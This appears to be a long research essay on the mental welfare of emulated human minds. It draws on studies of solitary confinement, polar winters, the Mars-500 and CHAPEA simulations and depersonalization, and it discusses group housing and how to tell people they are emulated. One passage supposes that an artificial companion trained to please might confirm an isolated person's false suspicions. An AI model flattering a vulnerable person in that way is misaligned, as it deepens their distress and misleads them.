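A prisoner in solitary lacks company, has little to do, can't leave, may not know when the confinement will end, and is often afraid of the people in charge. Many also suffer physically. Columbia Magazine's *The Trials of Solitary Confinement* describes interviews with more than a hundred men in Pennsylvania, who reported hunger and extreme heat or cold as well as psychological distress. At Walpole, the steel doors and confiscations deprived prisoners of conversation, daylight and books on the same day, so nobody can tell which loss caused the harm.

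People who choose to be alone provide a rough way to separate the effects of isolation from those of imprisonment, because they usually have no guards to fear and can go home. The French geologist Michel Siffre spent two months of 1962 in a cave without a clock, and came out on 14 September thinking it was 20 August. Ten years later he spent about six months in a cave in Texas, where he became so depressed that he thought about suicide. The Spanish climber Beatriz Flamini came out of a cave in April 2023 after 500 days, apart from a short break when some equipment failed. She had heard things that weren't there and thought that only 160 or 170 days had passed, but she said she hadn't wanted to leave.

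People respond very differently to long isolation. In the 1968 race to sail alone around the world without stopping, Bernard Moitessier liked the life so much that he abandoned the race and sailed on to Tahiti. Donald Crowhurst, another competitor, reported false positions. He faced financial ruin if he gave up and exposure if he finished, and he filled his logbook with delusional writing before he disappeared. Christopher Knight lived alone in the Maine woods for 27 years, stealing food and books from cabins, until police caught him in 2013.

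These are a few unusual people, and those who hate solitude don't become hermits. Still, Flamini had no daylight, clock or news for most of 500 days, harsher conditions than many prisoners face, and she was content. Being able to leave seems likely to matter more than anything else, followed by having something to do. But Siffre's second stay and the number of soldiers who quit the US Army's isolation rooms within four days suggest that company matters even when a person is safe, busy and free to go.

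| Ingredient | Evidence that it does harm | What an operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful contact | Siffre's depression; soldiers who asked to leave safe rooms | Arrange conversation every subjective day |
| Monotony | Sensory deprivation experiments | Provide work, books, news and places to go |
| Powerlessness | Volunteers who can leave often cope with stays that distress prisoners | Let the person call for company, slow down or pause without asking permission |
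| Unknown duration | Little direct evidence, since prison studies mix fixed and open-ended terms | Say when the next visit will be, in subjective days, and keep to it |
| Threat | Luigi and colleagues note that hostile staff may trouble prisoners as much as solitude | Remove it, and be open about changes to the person's world |

Powerlessness will be the hardest part of solitary confinement to remove. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) uses a definition on which one person is vulnerable to another if only the other can supply something needed for a good life, and is free to withhold it. An emulated person is vulnerable in this way for nearly everything, much as a small child is, but understands the situation as an adult would. Chomanski adds that vulnerability decreases if there are several independent suppliers, or if the supplier has less discretion. An operator could therefore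 give the person a line to friends or an outside doctor that staff can't switch off on their own authority.

Isolation can also be a relief. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that some mentally ill prisoners may be less likely to get worse in segregation because it is safer and more orderly. An emulated person who wants a month alone should be able to have it, provided they can end it whenever they like.

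### The 15-day limit

The Mandela Rules, the United Nations' current minimum rules for the treatment of prisoners, adopted in 2015, define solitary confinement as confining a prisoner for 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact. They prohibit it for an indefinite period or for more than 15 consecutive days.

The 15-day limit comes mainly from Juan Méndez, who proposed it in a 2011 report as the UN's special rapporteur on torture. He argued from the research he had surveyed that some of the psychological harm can become irreversible by then, though he acknowledged that any exact line was arbitrary. Haney had written in 2003 that every published study of involuntary isolation lasting more than 10 days had found negative effects. That claim was too strong, because a 2001 Canadian study had found that segregated prisoners improved over two months, although many participants dropped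 out.

No study has established that day 16 is much worse than day 14. Luigi and colleagues couldn't analyse length of stay because too few researchers had recorded it systematically. The 15-day limit is a sensible legal rule, but it isn't a measured threshold, and people have had serious trouble sooner. An operator shouldn't read it as permission to leave someone alone for two weeks.

The definition is more useful than the number because it sets a daily minimum of just over two hours of meaningful contact. If all of that contact were live conversation with biological people, the emulated person could live at most about 12 subjective days per outside day.

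### Would copies or artificial companions count?

An operator who wants to run someone faster than this has to provide company some other way. The cheapest option is a copy of the same person. Another is an artificial companion, such as a conversational AI with a virtual body, which needs no second brain model. There is no direct evidence on whether either would prevent the harms of isolation. Nobody has talked to a copy of themselves, and nearly everyone who talks to chatbots for company also has people around them, so their experience can't show what would happen to someone who had nobody else.

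A copy could be good company because it would understand exactly what the other was going through. But two copies made from the same saved state would have no news for each other, and would have the same grudges and blind spots. If one became convinced that the staff were lying, the other might agree for the same reasons. They would make better company after some months of separate work, when each had something to tell. Even then, neither could replace the original's husband or oldest friend.

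An artificial companion could bring in outside knowledge and would never tire of listening, but it might agree too easily. The man at Walpole had a neighbour whose account sometimes differed from his own, which made him doubt what he heard. A companion trained to please might instead confirm that the guards were whispering. The person would also know that the operator controlled the companion, so it would do little to make them less dependent on the operator.

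Until there is better evidence, operators should treat time with copies and artificial companions as an addition to contact with other people, and not count it towards the two hours. A short trial with two groups of copies, one with an artificial companion and one with human visitors, could show which helps more, but it should stop at the first sign of distress.

### Early signs, and the return to company

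The prison studies suggest watching for oversensitivity first, since it was the most common symptom at Walpole and nearly as common as rumination and anger at Pelican Bay. An emulated person might turn down the sound of the rain, stop eating certain foods because of the smell, or complain about a hum that never bothered them before. Staff should check the virtual world for a real fault, then see whether the complaint fades after a day with visitors. If it does, isolation is the more likely cause.

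Rumination is harder to see from outside. The person may return to the same remark in every conversation, or spend hours wondering what somebody meant by a short message. Grassian's patients ruminated on plumbing noises, which some thought the men upstairs were making on purpose.

Staff should handle suspicion carefully, because they can alter the virtual world, and an emulated person who thinks someone rearranged the room overnight may be right. The person can't tell a software update from a delusion unaided, but a log of every change, which they can read at any time, would let them check. If they stop believing the log, that is a more serious sign than the original suspicion.

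A person may deny all of this, as the Walpole men did at first. Someone who knew the original should ask, starting with open questions about how the days go. It also helps to measure things that don't depend on the person's account, such as how long they take to answer a call and how often they end one early.

Social withdrawal may become obvious only when a person is around others again. Luigi and colleagues describe prisons that bring people out of isolation gradually, through transition dormitories or with a fellow prisoner as a mentor, so that sudden contact doesn't overwhelm them. An emulated person who has been alone for a long time should first meet one familiar person, for as long as they want, before a reunion with the whole family.

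## Housing a small group together

Running several emulated people together at the same speed would avoid solitary confinement, but people who see only each other for months tend to sleep badly, quarrel and lose interest in things. Researchers have studied this in what they call isolated, confined and extreme environments, mostly Antarctic stations in winter, spacecraft, and sealed buildings where volunteers act out a flight to Mars.

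### Antarctic winters

The crew of the *Belgica* were the first people known to have wintered inside the Antarctic Circle, in 1898. ExplorersWeb's *Stir-Crazy in Antarctica* quotes their doctor, Frederick Cook, on the cold's "soul-depressing effects". Later explorers said little about such things because breakdowns did not suit their image. But nearly every early polar expedition had at least one member debilitated by depression or something similar, according to a 2008 review quoted in Mind Hacks' *A bipolar expedition* (2012).

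Lawrence Palinkas and Peter Suedfeld's *Lancet* review of the psychological effects of polar expeditions remains a standard summary. The best-known problem is winter-over syndrome, a mixture of disturbed sleep, poorer thinking, low mood and friction with other people. As many as half of polar expedition members may have periods of these symptoms, and about 5% need medication or therapy, according to USC School of Social Work's *Polar Expeditions Take Toll on Mental Health*. The Psychologist, a British magazine, also reports psychiatric disorders in about 5% of people at Antarctic stations, even though they had passed strict screening.

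Milder symptoms may be much more common. At Ukraine's Vernadsky station, 95% of the team had poor sleep, headaches or low mood in winter, compared with about half in other seasons, according to preliminary results in *Antarctica challenges the new horizons in predictive, preventive, personalized medicine*. On a European Space Agency blog, a member of a winter crew describes trying to turn off the gym lights by picking up the telephone next to the switch and wondering which number to dial.

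Palinkas and Suedfeld thought that winter-over syndrome overlaps with two other conditions, a change in thyroid hormones in polar regions and a mild form of winter depression. An emulated group should avoid both if its virtual world has warmth and daylight and the virtual thyroid works properly, but its members would still see the same few people every day.

Some people benefit from the experience. Palinkas, Suedfeld and Steel (1995) cite studies in which winterers became more self-reliant and had a lower long-term risk of hospitalization. They also cite a study in which people at the harsher stations had fewer symptoms. That is hard to explain if the environment causes most of the harm, although the harsher stations may have attracted or selected tougher people.

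Screening doesn't prevent every breakdown. In early 2025, South Africa's environment ministry said it was dealing with an alleged assault at its SANAE IV base, where a team of nine still had most of a year to spend together. The whole team had passed psychological assessments before leaving.

### Changes in the brain after a winter

In 2019 Alexander Stahn and colleagues reported that an Antarctic winter may also change the brain's structure. They followed four women and five men who spent 14 months at Germany's Neumayer III station, including nine months cut off from the outside world (Radio Canada International, *Do the extreme conditions of Antarctica change the human brain?*, 2019). The researchers compared brain scans from eight of the nine with scans of similar people who had stayed at home, the limbic reports. The dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps form memories, shrank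 by about 7%. The crew also did worse on tests of spatial processing and attention, according to *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain*.

The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How Extreme Environmental Conditions Affect the Human Brain* notes that Stahn advised caution because the group was so small. A larger study, described by India Med Today, supports the finding. Researchers scanned 25 people before a year at Concordia station, straight after it and five months later, along with 25 people who stayed at home. The crew lost grey matter in the hippocampus and other regions but had regained some by the last scan, and those who slept well lost less. Concordia is 3,230 metres above sea level, so thin air may have contributed there, but it can't explain the result from Neumayer, which stands on an ice shelf.

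The poorer test scores are more relevant than the shrinkage, because a simulated hippocampus will not physically shrink, and its connections will weaken only if the model includes that process. If the lower scores came from seeing the same rooms every day, an emulated group in a small virtual house could suffer the same decline. New places to explore would be an easy precaution, and staff could repeat the spatial tests from the baseline every few subjective months.

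### Six men in a chamber for 520 days

Mars-500 is a closer match for an emulated group, because the crew faced no cold, thin air or real danger. Six men aged 27 to 38 entered a sealed 550-cubic-metre chamber in Moscow on 3 June 2010 and came out on 4 November 2011. They had trained together, were paid and were free to quit, but none did.

In *Mars 520-d mission simulation reveals protracted crew hypokinesis and alterations of sleep*, Basner, Dinges and colleagues used wrist monitors to record the men's movement for 98% of the mission. The men became less and less active. In the last 130 days, the average man spent 1.12 hours less each day awake and active than in the first 130, and split that time about equally between sleep and rest. Activity jumped in the final 20 days although the men had no more work to do. Mission managers attributed the jump to anticipation of going home.

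The men reacted very differently from one another, which the averages don't show. Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, also gave the men weekly questionnaires about mood, stress and conflict. Before the mission, each man had taken a test of how much he distorts his answers to make a good impression. All the scores below run from 0 to 100.

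| Man | Sleep | Depression | Stress | Tendency to give flattering answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | At night, plus a daytime nap that grew longer | 0 | 0 | 81 |
| b | On a 25-hour day | 0 | 0.3 | 69 |
| c | Regular | 0 | 21.5 | 56 |
| d | Regular | 0.4 | 1.1 | 56 |
| e | Regular hours, but rated as poor | 12.1 | 31.1 | 25 |
| f | Worsening insomnia, 6.5 hours on average | 0.5 | 31.5 | 81 |

Crew member b's day was an hour too long, so his bedtime moved around the clock about every 25 days. For a fifth of the mission, he and a were asleep while the rest of the crew was awake, or the reverse. Crew member f, who was chronically tired, accounted for 64% of the crew's lapses on an attention test. Crew member e had some symptoms of depression in 93% of weeks, but they reached a mild level in only seven weeks and a moderate level in one.

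Basner and colleagues conclude that c and d were the only men without behavioural problems or distress. This may be too generous, since c rated his tiredness almost exactly as high as f did. The wrist monitors also recorded things that the men left out of their questionnaires. The depression questionnaire includes a question about changes in sleep, yet a and b, who kept the strangest hours in the chamber, ticked nothing on it in 74 weeks. The only man who regularly admitted to feeling low was the one least inclined to describe himself favourably. Basner and colleagues acknowledge that others may have felt the same and not said so.

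An operator who relied on questionnaires would have worried about e and overlooked b. Sleep times, reaction speeds and movement are harder to fake, and software can record them continuously.

### The third-quarter slump

Many writers on isolation say that morale is worst in the third quarter of a mission. *Biobehavioral and psychosocial stress changes during three 8–12 month spaceflight analog missions* explains the theory that this happens because the novelty has gone but a long stretch remains, and that morale recovers in the last quarter, when the end is in sight.

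The evidence that mood worsens in the third quarter of a mission is weak. *What We Know About Team Dynamics for Long-Distance Space Missions* (Bell, Brown and Mitchell, 2019) reviewed 72 sources on teams that lived and worked together. Negative feelings increased in the third quarter in three of the seven teams with enough data to compare. If feelings were equally likely to get better or worse, chance alone would produce three or four. In Mars-500, the average score for disturbed mood was 9.7 in the first quarter and between 10.6 and 10.7 in each of the other three. Depression scores rose in the second half, but mostly because of one crew member.

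Bell and colleagues also noticed that the two teams that spent a year or more in isolation both had a spike in disturbed mood about one year in. For the Mars-500 crew that was 70% of the way through, but for a crew wintering in Antarctica it would be close to the end. Time already spent in isolation may therefore matter more than the fraction of the mission completed, though two teams are too few to be sure.

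*Human social isolation and stress* suggests that the third-quarter slump, if it exists, may affect only people who know when their isolation will end. An emulated group with no end date would have no third quarter, and staff waiting for one might miss earlier trouble. Most of the sleep problems in Mars-500 began within the first 180 days and continued for the rest of the mission, according to Penn Today's *Sleep-wake cycles on a 520-day trip to Mars* (2013). A group emulated at 1,000 times normal speed would live through 180 days in 4.3 hours.

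### NASA's year in Houston

NASA runs its own simulated Mars missions, called CHAPEA, and the first crew entered in June 2023. The second crew entered a 1,700-square-foot 3D-printed habitat in Houston on 19 October 2025, according to Engadget's *NASA's second year-long Mars simulation mission ends today* (2026). All four members came out 378 days later, at the end of October 2026. *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* (Loggins, 2026) describes how they lived without windows, outside sounds or live calls to their families.

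It is encouraging that nobody left early, but that is weak evidence of how the crew felt, since nobody left Mars-500 either. The Mars-500 activity data came out more than a year after the mission and the mood data more than two years after it, so CHAPEA's results on mood and sleep might not appear until 2028 or 2029. NASA plans another yearlong mission, starting no earlier than August 2027.

### Why the crews are an imperfect guide

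Crews in Antarctica and in mission simulations have advantages that an emulated group may lack. Agencies select them for good health and stability, and pay them. They usually know when they will go home, and those in simulations can leave early. People in an emulated group might have no choice of companions, no date to look forward to and nowhere else to live. Their rate of psychiatric disorder could therefore be much higher than 5%.

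An emulated group could also have a far better life than a polar crew. Virtual rooms take few resources, so nobody has to share one. The group could have a town and a coastline instead of a cramped station, and hundreds of members instead of six. We can't tell from the research how much this would help, because Bell and colleagues left out individual data from stations with more than 40 people, and most of the sealed simulations had four to six.

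### Setting up the group

A larger group is safer because each person depends less on any one companion. In a group of six, someone who falls out with two others loses 40% of their companions, but in a group of 30 they lose only about 7%. A larger group is also more likely to include someone who shares an unusual interest, and an unhappy person can move to another house without leaving everyone they know. The main drawback is the cost of running more brains.

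Evidence about the best mix of people is scarce. Bell and colleagues could not say whether teams perform better when their members are similar in age or education. Knowing one another beforehand may help. In SFINCSS-99, an earlier Moscow simulation, several crews who had not trained together shared a facility. An incident on New Year's Eve between a woman in one crew and a member of another caused tension between the crews, and one member of her crew quit on day 63, probably because of it. Her crew's performance on a joint task fell sharply around then, but gradually improved. The men in Mars-500 had trained together and had no such crisis, but the two missions differed in many other ways. Future housemates should at least spend some time together before they commit, and anyone harassed by a housemate needs outside staff who will act quickly.

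Operators can also select people who cope well. In Mars-500, stable differences between the men accounted for 55% of the variation in their questionnaire answers, and most of these differences appeared early. A trial of a few months may therefore predict how someone will cope with a much longer stay. But selection can't help someone who has already been emulated and copes badly, so the operator has to change that person's housing.

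Everyone needs private space. *Effects of isolation, crowding, and different psychological countermeasures on crew behavior* describes Soviet chamber studies in which people marked out territories and sometimes became aggressive when others entered them. Each emulated person should have a room that nobody else can open. Privacy from staff is harder to provide, because the operator can in principle record everything. Cameras could see the Mars-500 crew everywhere except their sleeping quarters and washing areas. An operator could offer similar privacy by recording only a few agreed measurements, such as sleep times, in private rooms.

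The group also needs work that somebody outside wants done. In Mars-500, the men rated their workload at 43 out of 100 in the first quarter and 30 to 33 afterwards, and Basner and colleagues warn about boredom once the early work runs out. According to Penn Today, the crew became more alert around the simulated landing, but they also reported the most conflict with mission control then. Demanding work may be better for people than idleness even if it causes arguments. Leisure may matter too. Psychological problems are rare at India's Maitri station, and *Reasons for medical consultation among members of the Indian Scientific Expeditions* suggests that its games, library, television and place of worship may be the reason, though nobody has tested this.

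Groups should control most of their own schedule, but the daylight cycle should be fixed. The Mars-500 crew set their own lighting, which was dim and contained little of the blue light that best sets the body clock. Late evenings under room lights may have helped push b's bedtime later and later. A fixed cycle should make this less likely without forcing anyone to follow a timetable. A shared meal is also worth keeping. Even on his 25-hour day, b regularly came to breakfast, which gave him some time with the others.

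The group should know when the arrangement will end. The title of a study of Antarctic expeditioners during the COVID-19 pandemic, *It's just that uncertainty that eats away at people*, illustrates this, although the pandemic also gave them many other worries. An emulated group could live together for fixed terms, such as one subjective year, after which each member could stay, move to another group or live more slowly among biological people. Staff should explain that only the housing arrangement ends on that date, because an emulated person might reasonably fear that their life will end too.

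### Cliques, quarrels and silence

Asking each person privately whom they talk to most is a good way to find out who is being left out. After Mars-500, researchers asked each man to name two people. The others mostly named the same two, and nobody named one man who had rated himself the happiest of the six. His daytime naps may explain it, or he may have been lonely and unwilling to say so. Staff should visit someone whom nobody names, even if that person reports being content. In HUBES, another simulation, the crew disputed the commander's leadership in the first two months or so and later shut one member out, and the team's efficiency declined throughout.

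Hostility towards outside managers is common. The Mars-500 crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and eight with one another, and crew members e and f made 85% of these reports. Some of this anger may have come from tension inside the chamber, since it is less risky to be angry with mission control than with someone you live with. But mission control may also have made unreasonable demands. Basner and colleagues recommend giving crews more independence and involving the controllers in training before the mission. An emulated group's complaints, like one person's suspicions, may be justified, so staff should look into them before treating them as symptoms.

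Conflicts with mission control fell from 23 before the landing period to 12 after it, but the crew's growing detachment from mission control may explain part of the drop. Bell and colleagues found that commanders' daily reports became shorter over three other simulations. Antarctic crews can also go quiet through what researchers call psychological hibernation, in which people seek less stimulation and become emotionally flat. This may help them get through a hard winter, but a questionnaire that covers only distress could miss it. *The data on psychological adaptation during polar winter-overs* (Nicolas, Martinent and colleagues, 2020) describes a questionnaire developed with 140 winterers that also covers social relationships and commitment to work. It would suit an emulated group better than a depression scale alone, though people can give flattering answers to it too.

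Sleep times can reveal a split in the group as well as an illness. If half the members start getting up at noon, the two halves will soon have different friends and hear different news.

### When the whole group changes

If one member becomes callous or suspicious, the others are likely to notice, argue with them and perhaps tell staff. But when everyone changes together, nobody has reason to complain, because each member checks their opinions against people who have moved in the same direction, and outsiders start to seem strange. Friends' reports are among the best evidence that one person has changed, but they are almost useless if all the friends live in the group.

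Tests can still detect such a change, in one respect more easily than a change in one person. On the scale used earlier, one person's score has to move about 12 points to exceed measurement error. If every member's concern for outsiders fell by six points, most of the individual results would look like noise. But if the errors are independent, the average of six people has to move only about 5 points, and the average of 30 only about 2.3. Staff should therefore compare the group's average with the average of its members' baselines, because comparing members only with one another would not reveal a change they all shared. They should also test on several days so that one bad week doesn't affect everyone's scores.

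A change across the whole group can have several causes. A software fault could make everyone a little colder, and ageing changes people too. The group may also have developed its own culture, like the "microcultures" that Palinkas, in *On The Ice*, says influence how Antarctic groups behave and perform. Housing two groups separately on the same software could help an operator tell these causes apart. If both groups change in the same direction, the software or ageing is the more likely cause, but if only one does, the cause is probably something in that group's life.

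Moving a few people between groups each subjective year would also help, as long as they agree to go. Newcomers notice things that residents have stopped seeing, so staff should talk to them in their first few weeks, before they get used to the place.

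## Telling people that they are emulated

Newcomers to a group, like everyone they meet there, live in a world that somebody built, and the operator has to decide what to tell them about it. No human has ever lived with the knowledge of being an emulation, and the main psychological worry is that it might make people feel that they or their surroundings aren't real.

Psychiatrists call the feeling of being unreal depersonalization, and the feeling that the world is unreal derealization. *Dispositional Traits, Characteristic Adaptations, and Narrative Identity Reconstructions in Individuals With Depersonalization* describes people who feel "like a robot" or seem to observe their own perceptions from outside. Unlike people with psychosis, they still know that they and the world are real. Many nevertheless fear that they are becoming psychotic, according to the student thesis *Existence in a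 Shambles*.

Brief episodes of feeling unreal are common. Yang, Millman and colleagues (2023), in *The Prevalence of Depersonalization-Derealization Disorder*, cite an earlier review in which between 26% and 74% of people had experienced one at some point, often under stress or when exhausted. *Depersonalization-Derealization Disorder* puts the rate at about 66% among people going through a traumatic event. An emulated person who feels unreal in the first few hours is therefore reacting as most people do to a shock, and the feeling alone is not a sign that the copy has failed.

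Doctors diagnose depersonalisation disorder only when depersonalisation persists, causes distress and interferes with the person's life. Yang and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and found a rate of about 1% in the general population. The same two-question test identified 0.8% of German adults aged 35 to 74 but 11.9% of pupils aged 12 to 18. In *Depersonalisation disorder clinical features of 204 cases* (2003), the average age of onset was 22.8, and the condition tended to last. Someone scanned at 70 may be at less risk than someone scanned at 20. But if a settled life protects older people, rather than an older brain, waking as an emulation could remove that protection.

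### What produces the feeling

An emulated person cannot sense the computer they run on or how fast it runs. If the model is accurate and gets the input that the original would have received in a physical room, the room feels just as real. Any feeling of unreality must come from different input, an error in the model, or what the person knows and fears.

Sierra and Berrios (1998), in *Depersonalization*, trace the feeling of unreality to a damping of emotion. In their model, the left prefrontal cortex inhibits the amygdala, which normally helps give experiences their emotional colour. The body then reacts less, and people report the resulting flatness as unreality. The right prefrontal cortex also becomes more active and inhibits the anterior cingulate, which leaves the person alert but empty-minded and indifferent to pain. If the model is right, terror at the first waking could set off the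 damping even in a perfect copy.

Sierra and Berrios built the model largely from patients' descriptions and from similar cases in neurology. *Feeling Unreal*, a small brain-scanning study of people with the disorder, found no significant differences between them and healthy people in the prefrontal or cingulate cortex. That counts against the model, though a study this small could easily have missed a difference.

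*Depersonalisation disorder* (2003) proposes a rival account, in which a passing feeling of unreality becomes a disorder when someone takes it as a sign of madness or brain damage. The fear makes the feeling stronger, which seems to confirm the fear. *Co-occurrence of dissociation and anxiety and depressive disorders in adults* describes two samples of more than 200 patients each, in which 41% to 43% also had an anxiety disorder. This fits the account, but anxiety could result from feeling unreal as well as cause it.

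Rachael Murphy, a physician who reviewed the research, describes failures to combine information from the senses and disturbances in several large brain networks. *Stimulation of the Semicircular Canals or the Utricles by Clinical Tests* suggests that the senses may matter. Researchers stimulated the balance organs of amputees, in one test by putting water in the ear. After that test, the share of the 32 patients who said their body felt strange fell from 81% to 53%, and the share who felt detached from their surroundings fell from 44% to 16%. A virtual body whose balance signals disagree with what the person sees might make these feelings more common.

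### Unreality after virtual reality

People who put on a headset know that what they see is virtual, so studying them is the closest available test of how that knowledge affects people. Brown University's *VR and Reality Dissociation* describes an experiment by Frederick Aardema and colleagues (2010), who gave 30 people questionnaires before and after a virtual reality session. Symptoms of depersonalization and derealization increased, but without a comparison group the researchers couldn't tell whether virtual reality was responsible.

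*Virtual reality can induce mild and transient symptoms of depersonalization and derealization* (Dolan, 2022) reports a later trial with a comparison group. Researchers randomly assigned 80 healthy people to play the game *Skyrim* for half an hour, either in a headset or on an ordinary screen. Feelings of unreality rose in both groups, but more with the headset. These feelings stayed below the clinical level and appeared only straight after play, not a day or a week later.

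Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann (2023) surveyed 754 users for *Experiences of Depersonalization/Derealization Among Users of Virtual Reality Applications* and found no linear relationship between symptoms and hours of use over six months. Symptoms were more common among new users and people who had long sessions. Users may get used to virtual reality, but those who felt worst may also have given it up, which would lower the rate of symptoms among experienced users.

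These studies measured how the physical world feels to people who have just left a virtual one. An emulated person doesn't leave, and can compare the virtual world only with memories of a physical one. If switching between worlds causes the symptoms, an emulated person might have fewer of them, but if the virtual world's imperfections cause them, they might never stop.

How a person sees themselves may matter too. In *Out-of-body experience in virtual reality induces acute dissociation*, van Heugten-van der Kloet and colleagues (2018) showed 25 healthy people a live view of themselves from a camera in front of them. So an emulated person should at first see the world only through their own virtual eyes.

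### Believing that the world is staged

*The "Truman Show" delusion* (2012), by Joel and Ian Gold, describes five psychiatric patients who believed that hidden cameras were filming their lives for other people's entertainment. The name comes from a 1998 film about a man whose home town is the set of a television show. Five cases are too few to show how common the delusion is.

The Golds argue that the broad kinds of delusion stay the same while culture supplies the details. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) describes an American clinic where 104 of 201 patients with delusions had delusions about technology, and the odds of having them rose by about 15% a year. An emulated person who became psychotic for any reason, including lack of sleep, would probably have delusions about being emulated, so staff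 shouldn't conclude from the subject of the delusion that disclosure caused the illness.

Bokhari and colleagues also mention three people with no psychiatric history who developed psychosis related to the internet. All three were lonely or had suffered a recent loss, and they had little experience of the technology. Someone who has just woken as an emulation is likely to be in the same position.

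The belief "I am emulated, and somebody else controls this world" would be true, so doctors couldn't treat it as a delusion. Other beliefs that normally suggest severe illness might be partly true. *Can delusions be understood linguistically?* notes that psychiatrists widely regard beliefs such as having no brain, or not existing, as delusional elaborations of depersonalization. An emulated person who says "I have no brain" may mean that the biological one is gone, but "I don't exist" would still be worrying.

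Besides the log of changes to the virtual world, a clinician would need to know who can watch the person and which people in that world are artificial. The clinician could then ask how the person reached the belief and whether evidence could change it.

Some healthy people believe they may be living in a simulation. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations survive long enough to run many simulations of their ancestors, almost none that survive want to, or we are almost certainly in such a simulation. The philosopher David Chalmers puts the chance that we are in one at 25% or more. Neither seems distressed by this, and Bostrom thought the conclusion should make little difference to how people live.

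This is only mildly reassuring, since philosophers enjoy such questions and their daily lives don't depend on the answer. There seem to be no surveys comparing the distress of people who do and don't accept the argument. Still, the contrast with the Golds' patients is suggestive, because the patients thought that particular people were deceiving them, and Bostrom and Chalmers don't. The patients' distress may have come from their illness rather than from this belief, but an operator can at least make sure that an emulated person has no good reason to think they are being deceived.

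### Whether philosophy would help

Chalmers answers the worry more directly in his 2022 book *Reality+*. He argues that virtual objects are real digital objects, because they exist in a computer and affect what happens, and that people can live meaningful lives among them. He considers Robert Nozick's objection that most people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them pleasant experiences for life. Chalmers replies that Nozick's machine plays a script, while people in a virtual world can make their own choices and have genuine relationships.

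The argument applies less well to an emulated person than to someone who has always lived in a simulation. On Chalmers's view, a lifelong resident's word "tree" refers to virtual trees, so the resident is right to say there is a tree outside. The emulated person learned the word from physical trees, and can reasonably say that virtual ones aren't real trees. The argument works better for their friendships, work and promises, since none of these depends on being made of matter.

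Even someone who accepted every step of the argument might still feel unreal. People with depersonalization have that feeling even though they believe that the world is real. Conversely, according to *Ethical Challenges of Using Virtual Environments in the Assessment and Treatment*, when people stand at the edge of a virtual pit, their heart rates rise and they sweat more, even though they know that the pit is virtual. If Sierra and Berrios are right, an argument would do little to lift the inhibition of the amygdala.

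Philosophy could still help indirectly by changing how people interpret the feeling of unreality. An accurate brain model can't sense what it runs on, so an emulated person who has this feeling isn't detecting the emulation. They may be tempted to think they are, though, which could make a passing episode seem like a permanent discovery. Staff could point out that the feeling is common among biological people in physical rooms, and so isn't evidence about the room.

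### When to tell them

| Choice | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Consent and rehearsal before the scan | The person wakes to news they expected | Too late for someone whose brain is already in storage |
| Disclosure at first waking | The first thing staff say is true | A frightened person may not take it in |
| Gradual disclosure | A confused person has time to settle | Staff must leave a false impression in the meantime, and may keep delaying |
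| Concealment | No immediate shock | Staff and visitors have to lie indefinitely |

Consent and rehearsal work best when followed by disclosure at first waking. The scan destroys the brain, so anyone who remembers agreeing to it will wake up suspecting either that they are the emulation or that the procedure was cancelled. Staff should tell them immediately which is true.

Gradual disclosure makes more sense for people who never expected to wake, such as someone whose family had their brain preserved. Their situation partly resembles that of intensive-care patients. *A Case Report and Review of the Literature of ICU Delirium* explains that delusions in hospital can arise from a patient's physical and emotional state. Staff could give someone who wakes unexpectedly as an emulation a few hours to become coherent, but should answer a direct question truthfully. News such as a relative's death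 can wait a little longer than the fact of being emulated.

The best argument for not telling people that they are emulated is that expectations can cause symptoms, as Orne and Scheibe's alarm button experiment showed. Someone who believed they were recovering in an ordinary hospital might feel perfectly well, and their baseline tests would be easier to compare with the original's. But the original can take some of those tests in a headset to control for the virtual setting, and the emulated person has to live with the effects of knowing anyway.

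Concealment is also unlikely to last. If the chance of a glitch that reveals the truth is one in a thousand each subjective day, the chance of getting through n days without one is 0.999ⁿ, which is 69% after a year and 3% after ten years. At 1,000 times normal speed, ten subjective years pass in under four outside days. Visitors' mistakes and changes in the outside world would add to the risk.

A person who didn't know they were emulated would also have to make sense of the smaller glitches. *Understanding delusions* describes Maher's theory that delusions are the product of normal reasoning about abnormal experiences. Someone who saw a wall flicker could conclude that they were ill or, correctly, that somebody was tricking them. If staff treated that suspicion as an illness, they would teach a sane person to distrust their own judgement.

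After such a discovery, the person would have little reason to believe anything else the operator said, including reassurances about their safety. They might also wonder whether they had found out before and lost the memory in a rollback.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman compare emulation to waking from a coma and hold that nobody should use a digital mind for work without its informed consent, if it is able to consent. A person who doesn't know they are emulated can't give that consent. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), which follows a fictional emulation called Emma, Bradley and Saad also discuss systematic deception as a wrong in itself.

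### The first waking

The operator can prepare the short waking in the order of tests described earlier as follows.

1. **Rehearsal.** Before the scan, the original visits the virtual room by headset several times, with the friend who will be there at the waking. The original also records a message to the person who will wake. Testers give the Cambridge Depersonalization Scale, a standard questionnaire, before and after each visit, and record the original's heart rate at the edge of a virtual pit.
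2. **The room.** The person wakes at normal speed, in daylight, in a body that staff have already checked. The room is the one from the rehearsals.
3. **The first words.** The friend says that the scan worked, that the person is emulated and what the date is, then shows them how to pause or call for help. After that the friend should mostly listen.
4. **The first questions.** Staff ask what the person notices, without reading out symptoms. They don't ask for decisions about work or experiments.
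5. **The second conversation.** After a night's sleep, the friend repeats the main facts, in case the person was too shocked to remember them. Staff explain who can watch, when, and why.
6. **Follow-up.** Testers repeat the questionnaire on the first day, the next day and a week later, which were the intervals in the *Skyrim* trial, then every subjective month.

Testers need to adapt the questionnaire, because an emulated person might truthfully agree that they have no body. Testers could ask how the room and the person's hands feel compared with the rehearsals, and whether the feeling comes and goes.

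### Shock or a lasting disorder

| What staff see | What to suspect | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unreality comes in waves, is worst when the person is tired or afraid, and eases over days | Ordinary shock | Provide company and sleep, and keep the routine simple |
| It starts in the first minute and hardly varies, or changes with the virtual body's settings | A fault in the body or brain model | Check balance, touch and vision before offering therapy |
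| It lasts for weeks, with numbness and constant checking of whether it is still there | A lasting disorder | Start treatment and reduce other strains |
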